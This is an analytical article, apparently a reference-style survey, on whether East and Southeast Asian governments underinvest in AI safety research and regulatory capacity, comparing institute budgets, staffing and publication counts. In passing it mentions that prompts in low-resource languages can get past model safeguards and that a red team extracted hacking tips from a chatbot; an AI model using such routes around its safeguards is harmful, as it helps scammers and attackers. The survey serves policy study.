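# Underinvestment in AI safety and regulatory preparedness in East Asia and Southeast Asia

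## What is the claim, and what would make it true?

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Some researchers, campaign groups and officials say that too little of this work is done in East and Southeast Asia, home to some 2.3 billion people. They argue that governments and donors put too little money into research on how AI systems fail, that too few people have the skills to test those systems, and that the agencies that ought to regulate AI lack the staff, money and technical knowledge to do it.

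### Terms

How much AI safety work a country does depends on how AI safety is defined. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), a survey of eleven countries by the non-profit AI Safety Asia and the Brookings Institution, calls the concept "nebulous" and defines it broadly. It includes fairness, transparency and accountability, as well as projects to build language models for speakers of Khmer and other low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training or testing a model. It excludes subsidies that merely attract AI companies. A narrower definition covers only technical research on how AI systems fail and how to test, correct and control them. A Cambodian project to train a model on Khmer text counts under the broad definition but probably not under the narrow one.

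Much of the technical work is model evaluation, the structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves. Red teaming is a less structured version, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave so that its makers can fix the fault. Testers focus mostly on frontier AI, the most capable current models, and the companies that build them are mostly American and Chinese.

Since 2023 several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test models and advise ministers. Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute, is a research organisation inside a government department. Like most of the others, it does not license or fine anyone. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a comparison by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, found that Britain and the United States built new bodies, while the European Union and Singapore gave the role to existing ones. Unlike most institutes,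 the EU's AI Office also enforces a law. Japan, South Korea and Singapore each have an institute, but having one is little evidence that a country can regulate AI.

Hard law is binding, and a state can enforce it. Soft law is voluntary guidance. The standard example of hard law is the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and puts duties on the makers of high-risk systems. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a bloc of eleven states since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025, has produced only soft law on AI. It decides by consensus and avoids interfering in members' affairs, so its 2024 guide on AI governance sets out seven principles but doesn't penalize anyone for ignoring them.

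### Who says it, and in what words

Chua and colleagues cover all three parts of the claim. They list "constrained budgetary and governance capacity" and "limited technical capacity and human capital" among the problems that Southeast Asian governments share. Poorer states have to pay for basic infrastructure, which leaves AI safety "on the backburner". Low wages and a lack of training routes limit the supply of experts in countries like the Philippines. They also say that safety research is still a policy loophole.

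The evidence for this is mostly testimony. AI Safety Asia held six roundtables with more than 30 panellists between September 2024 and March 2025, and the report's three authors filled in the rest from documents. That is a reasonable way to learn what officials and experts worry about, but it did not include auditing any budgets. The report also proposes that Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines lead on research and that the other countries borrow their results, rather than asking every government to fund research. Under that division of labour, it would be sensible for Laos to spend almost nothing on research.

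In *AI safety needs Southeast Asia’s expertise and engagement*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2025) argue that a handful of countries make the decisions about frontier AI and that Southeast Asia has had "a missing seat at the table." Singapore chaired a session at the first global AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023, but Thailand and Vietnam did not attend. Ee and Kraprayoon, who both worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, want the region to build up its own talent and infrastructure, and they expect money to be short. Their piece is not fully independent support for Chua and colleagues, since Brookings published both pieces and Kraprayoon contributed to the later one.

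The plainest statement of the claim about regulation is *Beyond the Matrix*, a short article by Hpone Thit Htoo, a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. It identifies a "lack of binding enforcement" in ASEAN and wide differences in readiness among its members. Part of the worry is American export controls, because Chinese engineers had reportedly trained models in Malaysian data centres on chips they could not import. A Malaysian official might reasonably see that as an American problem, although Malaysia would lose investment if America tightened its chip controls.

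*Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (dig.watch, 2026) has the transcript of a panel held in New Delhi in February 2026. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, argued there that standards and laws with no institution to enforce them are only "strong on paper". Sangbu Kim, a World Bank vice president, said on the same panel that AI safety gets too little investment, but Kim was talking about the whole world, and a worldwide shortfall doesn't show that Asia is doing worse than other regions.

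Japan's own economy ministry, 経済産業省, described the staffing and budget of the country's AI safety institute as weak and its safety functions as insufficient in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026). Three months later the Cabinet Office, 内閣府, wrote in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) that the institute's staff and budget were "overwhelmingly" smaller than in Britain and the United States. According to its slides, the institute had largely written guides for companies because it lacked the people and computing power to build its own testing tools. Both documents set out plans to strengthen the institute, which gave the ministry and the Cabinet Office a strong reason to stress its weakness, and the government had by then added 8.8 billion yen.

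The South Korean lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon complained in September 2026 that the national institute had just six people doing technical evaluation, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*. Eleven months earlier, the institute's head had told Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, that sharply increased funding for 2026 would go to expanding its testing capacity, which suggests that money is not the only problem. The country also has too few staff working on its rules for high-impact AI, meaning AI used in areas such as hiring, lending and medicine. 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토*, reported that all eight people handling them at the responsible agency had other duties too. The agency's head accepted that staffing had been insufficient and promised to consider adding more.

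In *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, Koskinen says the Japanese institute has more money than it can use well, while dozens of researchers outside it work unpaid for want of about $2.1 million. Koskinen is the volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo and openly an interested party. If the account is roughly right, a total for national spending would not show that the institute has too few skilled people or that others with the skills go unpaid.

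### Too little compared with what?

"Underinvestment" means spending below some yardstick, and the people quoted above use at least three. They can give opposite answers for the same country.

Officials in Tokyo and Seoul mostly compare themselves with leading countries, above all Britain. 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) compares South Korea's six evaluators with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States. The British figure looks too high, because slides from Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) put Britain's whole staff at about 200, of whom 90 are specialists. The article seems to compare South Korea's technical team with Britain's entire institute, though the gap between six and 90 is still very large.

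The answer also depends on which leading country is the benchmark. The same slides list 31 people at Japan's institute, counting those who hold posts elsewhere, and about 30 at the American one as of 2024. By headcount, Japan was level with the United States and far behind Britain. But government headcount is a poor guide to American effort, because so much American safety work happens inside AI companies. The choice between comparing totals, spending per person or shares of national income matters too, since a small state will nearly always fall short on totals.

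A country's spending on AI safety can also be compared with its other spending on AI. Lee Joo-hee, a lawmaker from South Korea's ruling party, made this comparison in October 2026. 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reported Lee's finding that the science ministry planned to spend over 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and less than 30 billion on safety and trust, a 224-fold difference. This comparison has the advantage of holding a government to its own priorities, since a country that can spend so much on AI can't easily claim that it lacks the money for safety testing.

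But nobody has shown what the right ratio of safety spending to AI spending is. Safety research is mostly salaries, so even a generous programme would look small beside the cost of data centres. The ratio also falls whenever a government buys more hardware, even if its safety work hasn't changed, and it can't show that a state that spends nothing on AI is underinvesting in safety.

The most important comparison is between spending and the size of the risk, and it is also the hardest to make. By this test, a country underinvests if the next million dollars it spent on safety would prevent more than a million dollars' worth of harm. Applying the test requires estimates of the harm and of how much the spending would reduce it. Ee and Kraprayoon make a decent case that the harm is large. The United Nations estimates that hundreds of thousands of people work in scam centres run by criminal groups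 in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, and AI helps scammers impersonate others and talk to many victims at once. Prompts in less common languages can also get past a model's safeguards, so anyone who can use a translator can exploit a weakness in Thai or Khmer.

None of this settles the other estimate, of what local spending would achieve. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, told the New Delhi panel that small states rely on technology developed elsewhere and don't always get to set the rules, but that they still have agency. Singapore's spending reflects that view. However, a government that can't change how a foreign company trains its model can buy only some kinds of protection, such as local-language testing or fraud detection.

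The claim also depends heavily on whether we count catastrophes, low-probability events that could go as far as human extinction. Counting them makes the potential harm enormous, but a small state's spending may barely change their likelihood. Chua and colleagues treat catastrophic risk as important but less urgent for Southeast Asia, and would have ASEAN handle it.

Whether a country appears to underinvest in AI safety can depend on the measure used. Suppose a country of 10 million people spends $40 million a year on AI, including $2 million on safety, while a leading country spends $1 per person on safety, or 1% of its AI budget. The first country spends only 20 cents per person, so it falls short of the leader on that measure, even though it devotes a larger share of its AI budget to safety, at 5%.

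Now suppose that AI-assisted fraud costs the country's residents $100 million a year, and that spending another $3 million on testing and detection would cut those losses by $10 million. The country fails on risk, because the extra spending would save more than it costs. If the fraudsters work abroad and the same $3 million would cut losses by only $1 million, the country passes. If the government then buys a data centre for $960 million, safety's share of AI spending drops from 5% to 0.2%. The country now fails a comparison of spending shares that it passed before the purchase, even though it cut no safety jobs.

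Regulatory preparedness needs a more direct test, which is whether a state can make AI rules, check that people follow them and respond when something goes wrong. As Gobind's remark implies, passing a law isn't enough. A state without an AI law isn't necessarily helpless, since a capable data-protection or financial regulator can deal with much AI misuse under older laws.

### Dividing up the region

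Few statements hold for both China and Timor-Leste. Five groups make the differences manageable.

- China stands alone. It builds frontier models, and Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, a chapter on the countries that AI development has left behind, treat it as an exception to the usual story of scarce computing power and expertise. The Southeast Asian reports quoted above aren't about China at all.
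- Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are rich, technically strong and have AI laws. For them the question is whether anyone can enforce those laws, and whether safety has kept up with large AI budgets.
- Singapore also needs separate treatment. It has a safety institute and a much longer record of AI policy than its neighbours, and including it in a Southeast Asian average would flatter the other ten.
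- Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam are the larger Southeast Asian states. By mid-2025 all five had published national AI strategies and had adopted, or nearly adopted, broad voluntary frameworks.
- Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had no finished national AI strategy at that point.

The last two groups follow Chua and colleagues, who put six ASEAN members, including Singapore, ahead of the rest. *Malaysia’s role in AI safety in Southeast Asia*, by the Khazanah Research Institute (KRI) in Kuala Lumpur, describes a similar range, from Singapore to countries still working on internet access.

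The countries in the last group have the least in common. All are at an early stage of AI policy, but for quite different reasons. Brunei is wealthy and tiny, and its working group drafted a voluntary AI guide in three months by adapting ASEAN's. Cambodia sees itself as a consumer of AI and had a draft strategy out for comment in June 2025. Myanmar is in a civil war, and Timor-Leste is still building basic public services.

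Hong Kong is part of China, and most counts of research include it there. Its regulation needs separate mention because it has its own legal system and mainland AI regulations do not generally apply there. Mongolia, which has about 3.5 million people and no safety institute, is outside ASEAN and gets little attention in this literature. It is probably closest to the last group. North Korea publishes no usable figures on AI budgets, staff or rules, so the comparison excludes it.

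## How much money does the region put into AI safety?

Most of the traceable public money goes to three national safety institutes, in Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Japan publishes the most detail, and its government says it has spent too little.

### Japan before the expansion

The complaint rests on a table in April 2026 slides from Japan's Cabinet Office. The table lists 380 million yen for Japan's institute, from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget (extra spending that parliament approves partway through the year). It lists an initial budget of £100 million for Britain's institute, or about 20 billion yen, which is 53 times as much. Japan's 380 million yen comes to about 12 million yen ($76,000) for each of the institute's 31 people, which leaves little for computing after salaries. Some of the 31 also hold posts at the institute's host, the Information-technology Promotion Agency,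 or at the research institute RIKEN. Those employers may cover part of their wages, which would leave the institute slightly more to spend.

The 53-fold gap is not quite fair, because it compares a one-year top-up in Japan with a starting fund in Britain. Britain's AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million per financial year. At the exchange rate in the slides, that is 13.2 billion yen, still about 35 times the Japanese figure.

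The American column lists $10 million for 2024, only about four times Japan's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, still puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of Britain's. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its staff does seem to have grown from about 30 in 2024 to about 60, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). Before its expansion, Japan therefore had roughly half the American centre's staff and a quarter of its money. The gap is real, but "overwhelmingly smaller" fits only the comparison with Britain, which is the outlier.

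Even the British headcount is uncertain. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times) reports roughly 100 employees, half the number in the Japanese slides. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. A total of 200 is therefore plausible, and the newspaper's figure probably covers only the technical staff.

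Britain gets good value for this money. The Star describes a red team that took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. Japan's institute did not get it, even though it had signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic six months earlier. The British institute also works closely with its country's intelligence agencies, and that may have mattered more to Anthropic than Japan's small budget.

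According to the Cabinet Office (内閣府), Japan's AI safety institute lacks the people and money to test models for back doors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. For the same reason, it doesn't test whether a model malfunctions by design or pushes users towards particular political ideas. The institute was supposed to coordinate safety work at the national research institutes but mostly passes on their results. For example, the National Institute of Informatics built a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer, and the safety institute gave it to other countries under its own name. Contractors including NEC wrote a tool that automatically checks for harmful output, apparently the same one that the safety institute claims in its annual report to have developed.

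The Japan AI Safety Institute also has problems that a bigger budget alone would not fix. It says limits on civil servants' pay make it hard to recruit when AI specialists are scarce everywhere. The institute, which calls itself a "virtual organization", answers to a dozen ministries and agencies and works with five research bodies, each with its own rules for handling information. It says this slows its responses. Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also a senior executive at the insurer Sompo Holdings.

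### The expansion plan

Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported that the government's draft national AI plan would double the institute's staff "immediately", from roughly 30. On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 people, on a par with Britain. A committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed 60 as a first step, with secondments from every ministry and salaries above the civil-service scale.

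By the time Takaichi gave that instruction, the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 had already provided 8.8 billion yen to strengthen the institute, 23 times the earlier 380 million. That is $55 million at about 161 yen to the dollar, more than five times the annual budget of the American centre and about three-fifths that of the British one. At least for now, Japan is no longer far behind the leading countries in funding.

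Staff numbers have moved much more slowly. Under the Cabinet Office's roadmap, the institute would reach 60 people during fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and 100 by fiscal 2028. The roadmap gives no date for reaching Takaichi's 200. At the end of March 2026, three months after the promise to double the staff immediately, the institute still had about 30 people, including part-timers.

To speed up staffing, Japan's Cabinet Office asked other ministries to lend 13 officials for one or two years each, starting between April and July. Three would work on AI security and five on guidelines for fields such as health care and finance, including data quality and certification. Three would handle administration, one foreign relations and one a survey of how people use AI. Even if all 13 arrived, the institute would need about 16 more people to reach 60. A July slide deck from the Japan AI Safety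 Institute (2026) shows three teams, down from six in March, but gives no headcount. The last published figure is therefore still about 30, though the current number is probably higher.

Japan has more money per staff member than Britain. Britain's £66 million works out to £330,000 (about $440,000) for each of 200 staff. Japan's 8.8 billion yen would be about $900,000 each for a staff of 60, or $1.8 million each for a staff of 30. This lends some support to Koskinen's complaint that the Japanese institute has more money than it can use well.

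It doesn't prove waste, because much of the money isn't meant for the institute's own staff. In the plan from 経済産業省, the economy ministry, which covers part of the sum, the money passes from the Cabinet Office to the ministry, then to the institute's host agency, and then to private companies under contract. By March 2027 they are to produce:

- a guide to using AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and a tool for testing them
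- three datasets for training and testing
- an evaluation program
- a scheme for certifying AI systems as safe.

Another part of the 8.8 billion yen pays a national laboratory to study the safety of robots that work beside people. For frontier models, the money covers a study of how to test them before release, as a step towards a dedicated testing facility. The budget therefore pays for less frontier testing than a comparison with Britain suggests. The economy ministry also lists higher private investment in AI as a goal of its part of the programme. That goal is defensible, since companies may hesitate to adopt systems that nobody has checked, but it means part of Japan's safety budget is also industrial policy.

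A one-off budget also makes hiring harder, because someone leaving a company for the institute would want to know that the job will still exist in 2028. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office was still looking for a stable source of funds, and its plan to take joint charge of the institute needed a change in the law. Britain's institute has longer-term funding and pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, but The Star still describes recruitment there as a challenge, because AI companies pay far more.

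### Safety's share of Japan's AI budget

Takaichi's December 2025 instructions mention more than 400 billion yen for AI measures in that year's economic package. The institute's 8.8 billion yen is less than 2.2% of that.

A broader definition of safety raises the share. Japan's Cabinet Office published a breakdown in December 2025 that appears to cover the same package. It lists 24 billion yen, at most 6% of the package, under the heading of making AI trustworthy. That includes the institute, research on the transparency of generative models, technology against false information online, and help for ASEAN countries with AI rules and training. Developing AI received 360.5 billion yen, 15 times as much.

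The share is even smaller if spending on chips is included. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 1.5-Fold Rise in Industry Min. FY 2026 Budget* (2025), the government planned to spend 1,239 billion yen on AI and chips in fiscal 2026. The institute's 8.8 billion yen is 0.7% of that, although the two sums come from different budgets.

Japan's ordinary budget for fiscal 2026 shows how much a single purchase can change the share of AI funding that goes to governance. Ministries requested 188.9 billion yen for AI, plus some items without a price, according to the Cabinet Office's summary of the request, *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. Of this, 3.6 billion yen, or 1.9%, was for ensuring that AI is used properly. The final budget, in the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, was 502.7 billion yen, with 455.9 billion for developing AI and 43.8 billion for using it. That left about 3 billion yen for everything else,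 so governance got at most 0.6%.

Nearly all of the fall in safety's share came from one new item, 387.3 billion yen for a Japanese AI model meant to control robots and other machines. Chen (2026) reports in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* that a consortium led by SoftBank will build the model and could receive up to 1 trillion yen over five years. If the government had funded the full safety request of 3.6 billion yen, the share would still have dropped to 0.7%. Without the SoftBank project, the 3 billion yen for safety would have been 2.6% of the budget.

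| Safety money | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8 billion yen for the institute | AI measures in the same package, over 400 billion yen | at most 2.2% |
| 24 billion yen for trustworthy AI | AI measures in the same package, over 400 billion yen | at most 6% |
| 8.8 billion yen for the institute | AI and chips, fiscal 2026 plan, 1,239 billion yen | 0.7% |
| 3.6 billion yen for proper use of AI | AI request for fiscal 2026, 188.9 billion yen | 1.9% |
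| At most 3 billion yen for governance | AI budget for fiscal 2026, 502.7 billion yen | at most 0.6% |

The 2.2% is probably the fairest figure for the institute, since both amounts come from the same package and would be spent over roughly the same period. But it isn't obviously low, because Britain also clearly spends far more on hardware than on safety. Britain's institute gets £66 million a year and has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Dividing one amount by the other wouldn't give a comparable percentage, because the computing was funded over several years.

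A proper comparison would need each government's total AI spending, and good figures are scarce. A chart in March 2026 slides from Japan's Cabinet Office lists government investment in AI between 2019 and 2023 as $10 billion each for Japan and South Korea, $26 billion for Britain and $329 billion for the United States. The American figure is far too high to be government spending and looks like private investment, which the same slides list as $109 billion for 2024 alone. The chart therefore can't be used to calculate the share of government AI spending that goes to safety.

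Japan also funds AI safety work outside the institute. The budget request for fiscal 2026 included 2.79 billion yen for the education and science ministry's research on making generative models transparent and reliable. That is about seven times the 380 million yen in the Cabinet Office's comparison with Britain, so the comparison leaves out much of Japan's safety work.

*Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a $63 million cybersecurity package from November 2026 that includes an AI-powered team to search for vulnerabilities, better threat intelligence and faster incident response. The package is larger than the institute's 8.8 billion yen. Much of it counts as AI safety if preventing misuse does, but almost none of it would under the narrow definition.

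### South Korea

South Korea planned its institute for about 30 people, similar to Japan's. South Korea's AI budget is growing even faster. Digital Today (2026) reports that the government budgeted 9.9 trillion won for AI in 2026, about three times the previous year's amount. The science ministry has 5.1 trillion won of this, centered on high-performance computing, and the industry and small-business ministries together have 2.6 trillion won.

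An institute of 30 people can account for only a tiny part of such a budget. If each person cost 200 million won a year, including computing and overheads, the institute would cost 6 billion won, or 0.06% of the total. To match Japan's 2.2%, it would need 218 billion won, more than 7 billion per staff member. The 200 million figure is an assumption, but even tripling it would raise the institute's share to only about 0.18%.

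The 224-fold gap that the lawmaker Lee Joo-hee found in South Korea's plans for 2027 is more useful, because it covers all of the science ministry's work on safety and trust, which was to get roughly $20 million. The nearest Japanese equivalent combines the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 with the ordinary one for fiscal 2026. Together they provide about 816 billion yen for developing AI and at most 27 billion for trust and governance, a 30-fold gap. The budget categories don't match exactly, and Japan's include work on online falsehoods that South Korea may pay for elsewhere, but these differences alone can't explain why South Korea's gap is about seven times as large. On this measure South Korea has the weaker record, even though its institute and Japan's were designed to be about the same size.

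South Korea gives its AI safety centre $20 million, twice what the American government gives its own. South Korea has less than a sixth of America's population, so it spends more than 12 times as much per person.

The South Korean institute may be able to expand its testing somewhat by reassigning staff before it hires anyone. If it has reached its planned size, the six technical evaluators reported in September 2026 are about a fifth of its workforce, while specialists make up nearly half of the staff at Britain's institute. The definitions may differ, however, since a researcher who designs tests might not count as an evaluator.

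### Singapore

Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. The government had set up the centre in 2022 with S$50 million. If that money was meant to last five years, it comes to S$10 million a year, a little under US$8 million. This is less than the American centre receives, but Singapore has only about six million people, so it is roughly US$1.30 per resident. Britain spends about the same per person, Japan's 8.8 billion yen is about 45 cents per person, and the American centre's funding is 3 cents per person.

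These figures somewhat overstate Singapore's investment in AI safety. The centre began with a broader purpose, including technology for protecting privacy, so not all of the S$50 million should count as AI safety funding. The sum also dates from before the centre became a safety institute in 2024, so it is little guide to current spending. A headcount would be hard to compare with Japan's, because a university centre draws on academics and students who also do other work.

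Singapore does well on safety funding as a share of AI spending. In 2024 the government promised more than S$1 billion over five years for AI computing, talent and industry. The centre's S$50 million equals about 5% of that, more than double the Japanese institute's share of Japan's package, though the periods overlap only partly.

Singapore also produces a lot of visible work on a small budget. In 2025 its institute published detailed reports on two rounds of international joint testing, one of which examined how to evaluate models across languages. Singapore runs a red-teaming challenge that draws foreign participants. The Japan AI Safety Institute took part in the January 2026 round and brought Japanese security companies to learn the techniques.

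### Money from donors and money that budgets hide

Most of the other Southeast Asian governments have no safety institute, so there is no institute budget to compare. But Japan spends part of its 24 billion yen for trustworthy AI on helping ASEAN countries write rules, develop technology and train people. The Japanese institute also teaches on a joint programme with Japan's development agency and the ASEAN-Japan cybersecurity training centre. The cost of teaching officials from Laos or Cambodia about AI risks might therefore appear only in Japan's accounts.

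Philanthropic funding is even harder to add up, and there is no reliable total for the region. Foundations usually publish grants one at a time under the recipient organisation's name, and a grant to an American or British group can pay for a researcher in Singapore or Manila. Koskinen's estimate for Japan, about $2.1 million, measures what unpaid researchers need, not what donors have given. That is about 4% of the 8.8 billion yen that went to strengthening the institute. If Koskinen is right about the researchers' skills, paying them would be one of the cheapest ways to increase safety work in Japan, though a funder would want to see their work first.

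Foreign governments give grants too. The British AI Security Institute has more than £15 million for outside research teams and wants to speed up work globally. Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) describes a fund of about 3 billion yen, announced by the British and Canadian institutes in July 2025, for research on aligning advanced AI with human values. A team in Seoul or Tokyo could in principle be funded by British public money, in which case its own government's spending would understate the work done in the country.

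Even Japan's unusually detailed tables are incomplete. Officials leave a programme out of the total when they can't separate its AI portion, and they list some items only as an unspecified part of a larger sum. The request for fiscal 2026, for example, includes technology against false information in a 1.5 billion yen sum without giving its share. When a ministry lends an official to the institute and keeps paying the salary, the cost may stay in that ministry's accounts. Bank supervisors who check a lender's credit model do AI safety work of a kind, but their wages count as financial regulation.

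Company spending is the largest gap in the data. Developers have no general duty to publish what they spend on testing their models, and this spending can be hard to separate from other development costs because the same engineer may both improve a model and look for faults in it. The gap matters most in China, Japan and South Korea, where large companies build their own models. Laos and Timor-Leste have no such developers, so much less company spending is hidden there.

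## How much safety research does the region do, and who does it?

Safety budgets don't include the work of professors who study AI failures while on ordinary university salaries, so published papers are a better guide to that research. China publishes far more of them than any other country in the region. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts 6,772 English-language papers on AI safety from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a Chinese organisation, or 12% of the world's total. Only the United States had more, with 11,829 (21%). Japan came tenth with 931 (about 2%), and no country in the region besides China had more.

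ETO also counts the most-cited 10% of each year's papers. China is again second in the world, with 916, while Singapore is seventh with 165 and South Korea is tenth with 99. Japan drops out of the top ten. Singapore has about 27 of these papers per million residents, compared with about five in the United States and fewer than one in China.

Adding these figures together would overstate the regional total, because ETO credits a paper to every country where one of its authors works. According to ETO's *Singapore's AI research collaboration with China more than doubled*, researchers in the two countries have written over 10,000 AI papers together since 2010, so some of Singapore's 165 papers are probably also among China's 916. ETO ignores authors' nationality, so a paper by a Vietnamese doctoral student in Singapore counts toward Singapore's total, and one by a Malaysian at a company in California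 counts toward the United States' total.

### How ETO finds the papers

The worldwide total is about 56,000 papers, too many for ETO's staff to read. They read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked which were relevant to AI safety. They then wrote 83 rules, mostly keyword searches and publication date checks, to roughly label these articles and 15,000 others. They used the rough labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts papers into categories.

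ETO's *Documentation* for the underlying database reports that about 73% of the papers the classifier marks as safety research are correct, according to the staff's own labels, and that the classifier finds about 80% of the papers it should. These errors nearly cancel out in a total. If the classifier marks 1,000 papers, about 730 are correct and it has missed about 185 others, so the true number is about 915. For a single country, the errors cancel out this way only if the classifier has about the same error rates there as elsewhere. Some of the errors arise because safety research is hard to define, and two people labelling the same 256 papers agreed on only 75% of them.

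ETO's *How we define AI safety* defines the field very broadly, as any research focused on making AI systems work as intended in the real world with few harmful side effects. Papers on why a program flagged a tumour in a scan or on bias in lending models both count. Most work on privacy-protecting machine learning does not, which excludes much of what Singapore's Digital Trust Centre originally did. Policy papers are less likely to qualify than technical ones. Collecting Khmer text to train a model probably wouldn't count, but testing that model's safeguards in Khmer would.

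ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, an analysis of papers from 2017 to 2022, includes data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data), algorithmic fairness and gender bias among its prominent topics. Someone worried mainly about loss of control over advanced AI would want a much narrower count, which might rank countries differently.

The counts also leave out a lot of work. ETO includes only papers with an English title or abstract, so it misses work published solely in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The gap is probably worst for China because, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the tool that displays the counts, Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to get. The counts also exclude unpublished research, including most of what companies and armies keep private. China's real output is therefore higher than 6,772 papers, by an unknown amount.

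Differences between ETO's successive reports are not reliable evidence of trends. The American share of safety papers was 40% for 2017–2022, then 30% for 2018–2023 in ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, and is now 21%. China's was 12% each time. If these figures were comparable, American papers would have fallen from about 13,500 to 11,829 between the last two editions, while the world total rose by about 11,000. The American share more likely dropped because ETO improved how it matches authors to organisations and countries, a change described in its *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*.

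### Safety compared with other AI research

China publishes so much AI research that it could produce many safety papers without its researchers giving safety much priority. A specialisation ratio adjusts for this by dividing a country's share of the world's safety papers by its share of all AI papers. A ratio of 1 means that a country does as much safety research as its total AI output would suggest, and a ratio of 0.5 means it does half as much.

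By ETO's count, China produced 459,932 AI papers in 2019–2024, or 25% of the world total, and 12% of the world's AI safety papers. Dividing its share of safety papers by its share of all AI papers gives a ratio of 0.48. The American ratio is 1.5 (21% divided by 14%). The rounded percentages are too crude for Japan, where 2% divided by 3% gives 0.67 but the actual numbers of papers give 0.53. A safer method is to divide the fraction of a country's AI papers that are about safety by the fraction for the whole world, about 3%, which gives the same ratio without most of the rounding error.

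| Country | Papers included | Safety papers | All AI papers | Safety as a share of AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | 1.5 |
| China | All | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | 0.48 |
| Japan | All | 931 | 57,389 | 1.6% | 0.53 |
| South Korea | All | at most 931 | 47,772 | at most 1.9% | at most 0.64 |
| China | Most cited | 916 | 59,577 | 1.5% | 0.50 |
| South Korea | Most cited | 99 | 6,908 | 1.4% | 0.46 |
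| Singapore | Most cited | 165 | at most 5,198 | at least 3.2% | at least 1.0 |

ETO's tables list only the top ten countries, so the figures for South Korea and Singapore are partial. South Korea can't have more safety papers than Japan, which is tenth, so its ratio is at most 0.64. Among the most-cited papers, where South Korea appears in both tables, its ratio is 0.46. Singapore is in the table of most-cited safety papers but not the matching table for all AI, where Saudi Arabia is tenth with 5,198 papers. Singapore's ratio is therefore at least about 1.0, and it is at most about 2.4 because Nanyang Technological University alone had 2,244 highly cited AI papers.

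Singapore is the only one of the four countries whose safety research, relative to its AI output, matches or exceeds the world average, at least among influential papers. China, Japan and South Korea do roughly half the average amount. At the world rate, China would have published about 14,000 safety papers, more than the United States, and Japan about 1,750.

Both shares in the ratio have to come from the same database. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, puts China's share of AI papers at nearly 36% in 2025. Dividing ETO's 12% by that figure would lower China's ratio to a meaningless 0.33, because Hung uses a different database and splits the credit for a joint paper between countries, while ETO gives each country full credit. Hung's figure also covers only one year.

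The ratios for China and Japan are averages over six years, and ratios for 2024 alone would probably put both countries closer to the United States. Between 2019 and 2024, China's safety papers grew by 365% and its AI papers by 119%, so the share of its AI research devoted to safety roughly doubled. The share also roughly doubled in Japan, where safety papers grew by 130% and AI papers by 14%. In the United States, it rose by about a quarter.

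Classifier errors could produce a ratio of 0.5 only if they differed greatly between countries, although the difference between Japan's 0.53 and China's 0.48 is too small to mean anything. The missing Chinese-language papers are a more serious problem, but they lower both China's safety count and its AI count. They bias the ratio downwards only if Chinese researchers publish a larger share of their safety work than of their other AI work in Chinese. That is possible for research on domestic rules or content controls. Still, ETO's two earlier editions also found that Chinese authors were less common in safety research than in AI research overall.

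A low ratio doesn't prove that a country does too little safety research, because the country could raise it by publishing fewer AI papers on other topics. State Grid, China's main electricity company, published 1,834 AI papers in this period. If many of them are about forecasting demand or inspecting power lines, they lower China's ratio without creating much need for research on frontier models. The ratio also doesn't measure how careful the research is or whether anyone used the results. It would be nearly useless for the smaller Southeast Asian countries, where a handful of papers could double it.

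### Universities and public institutes

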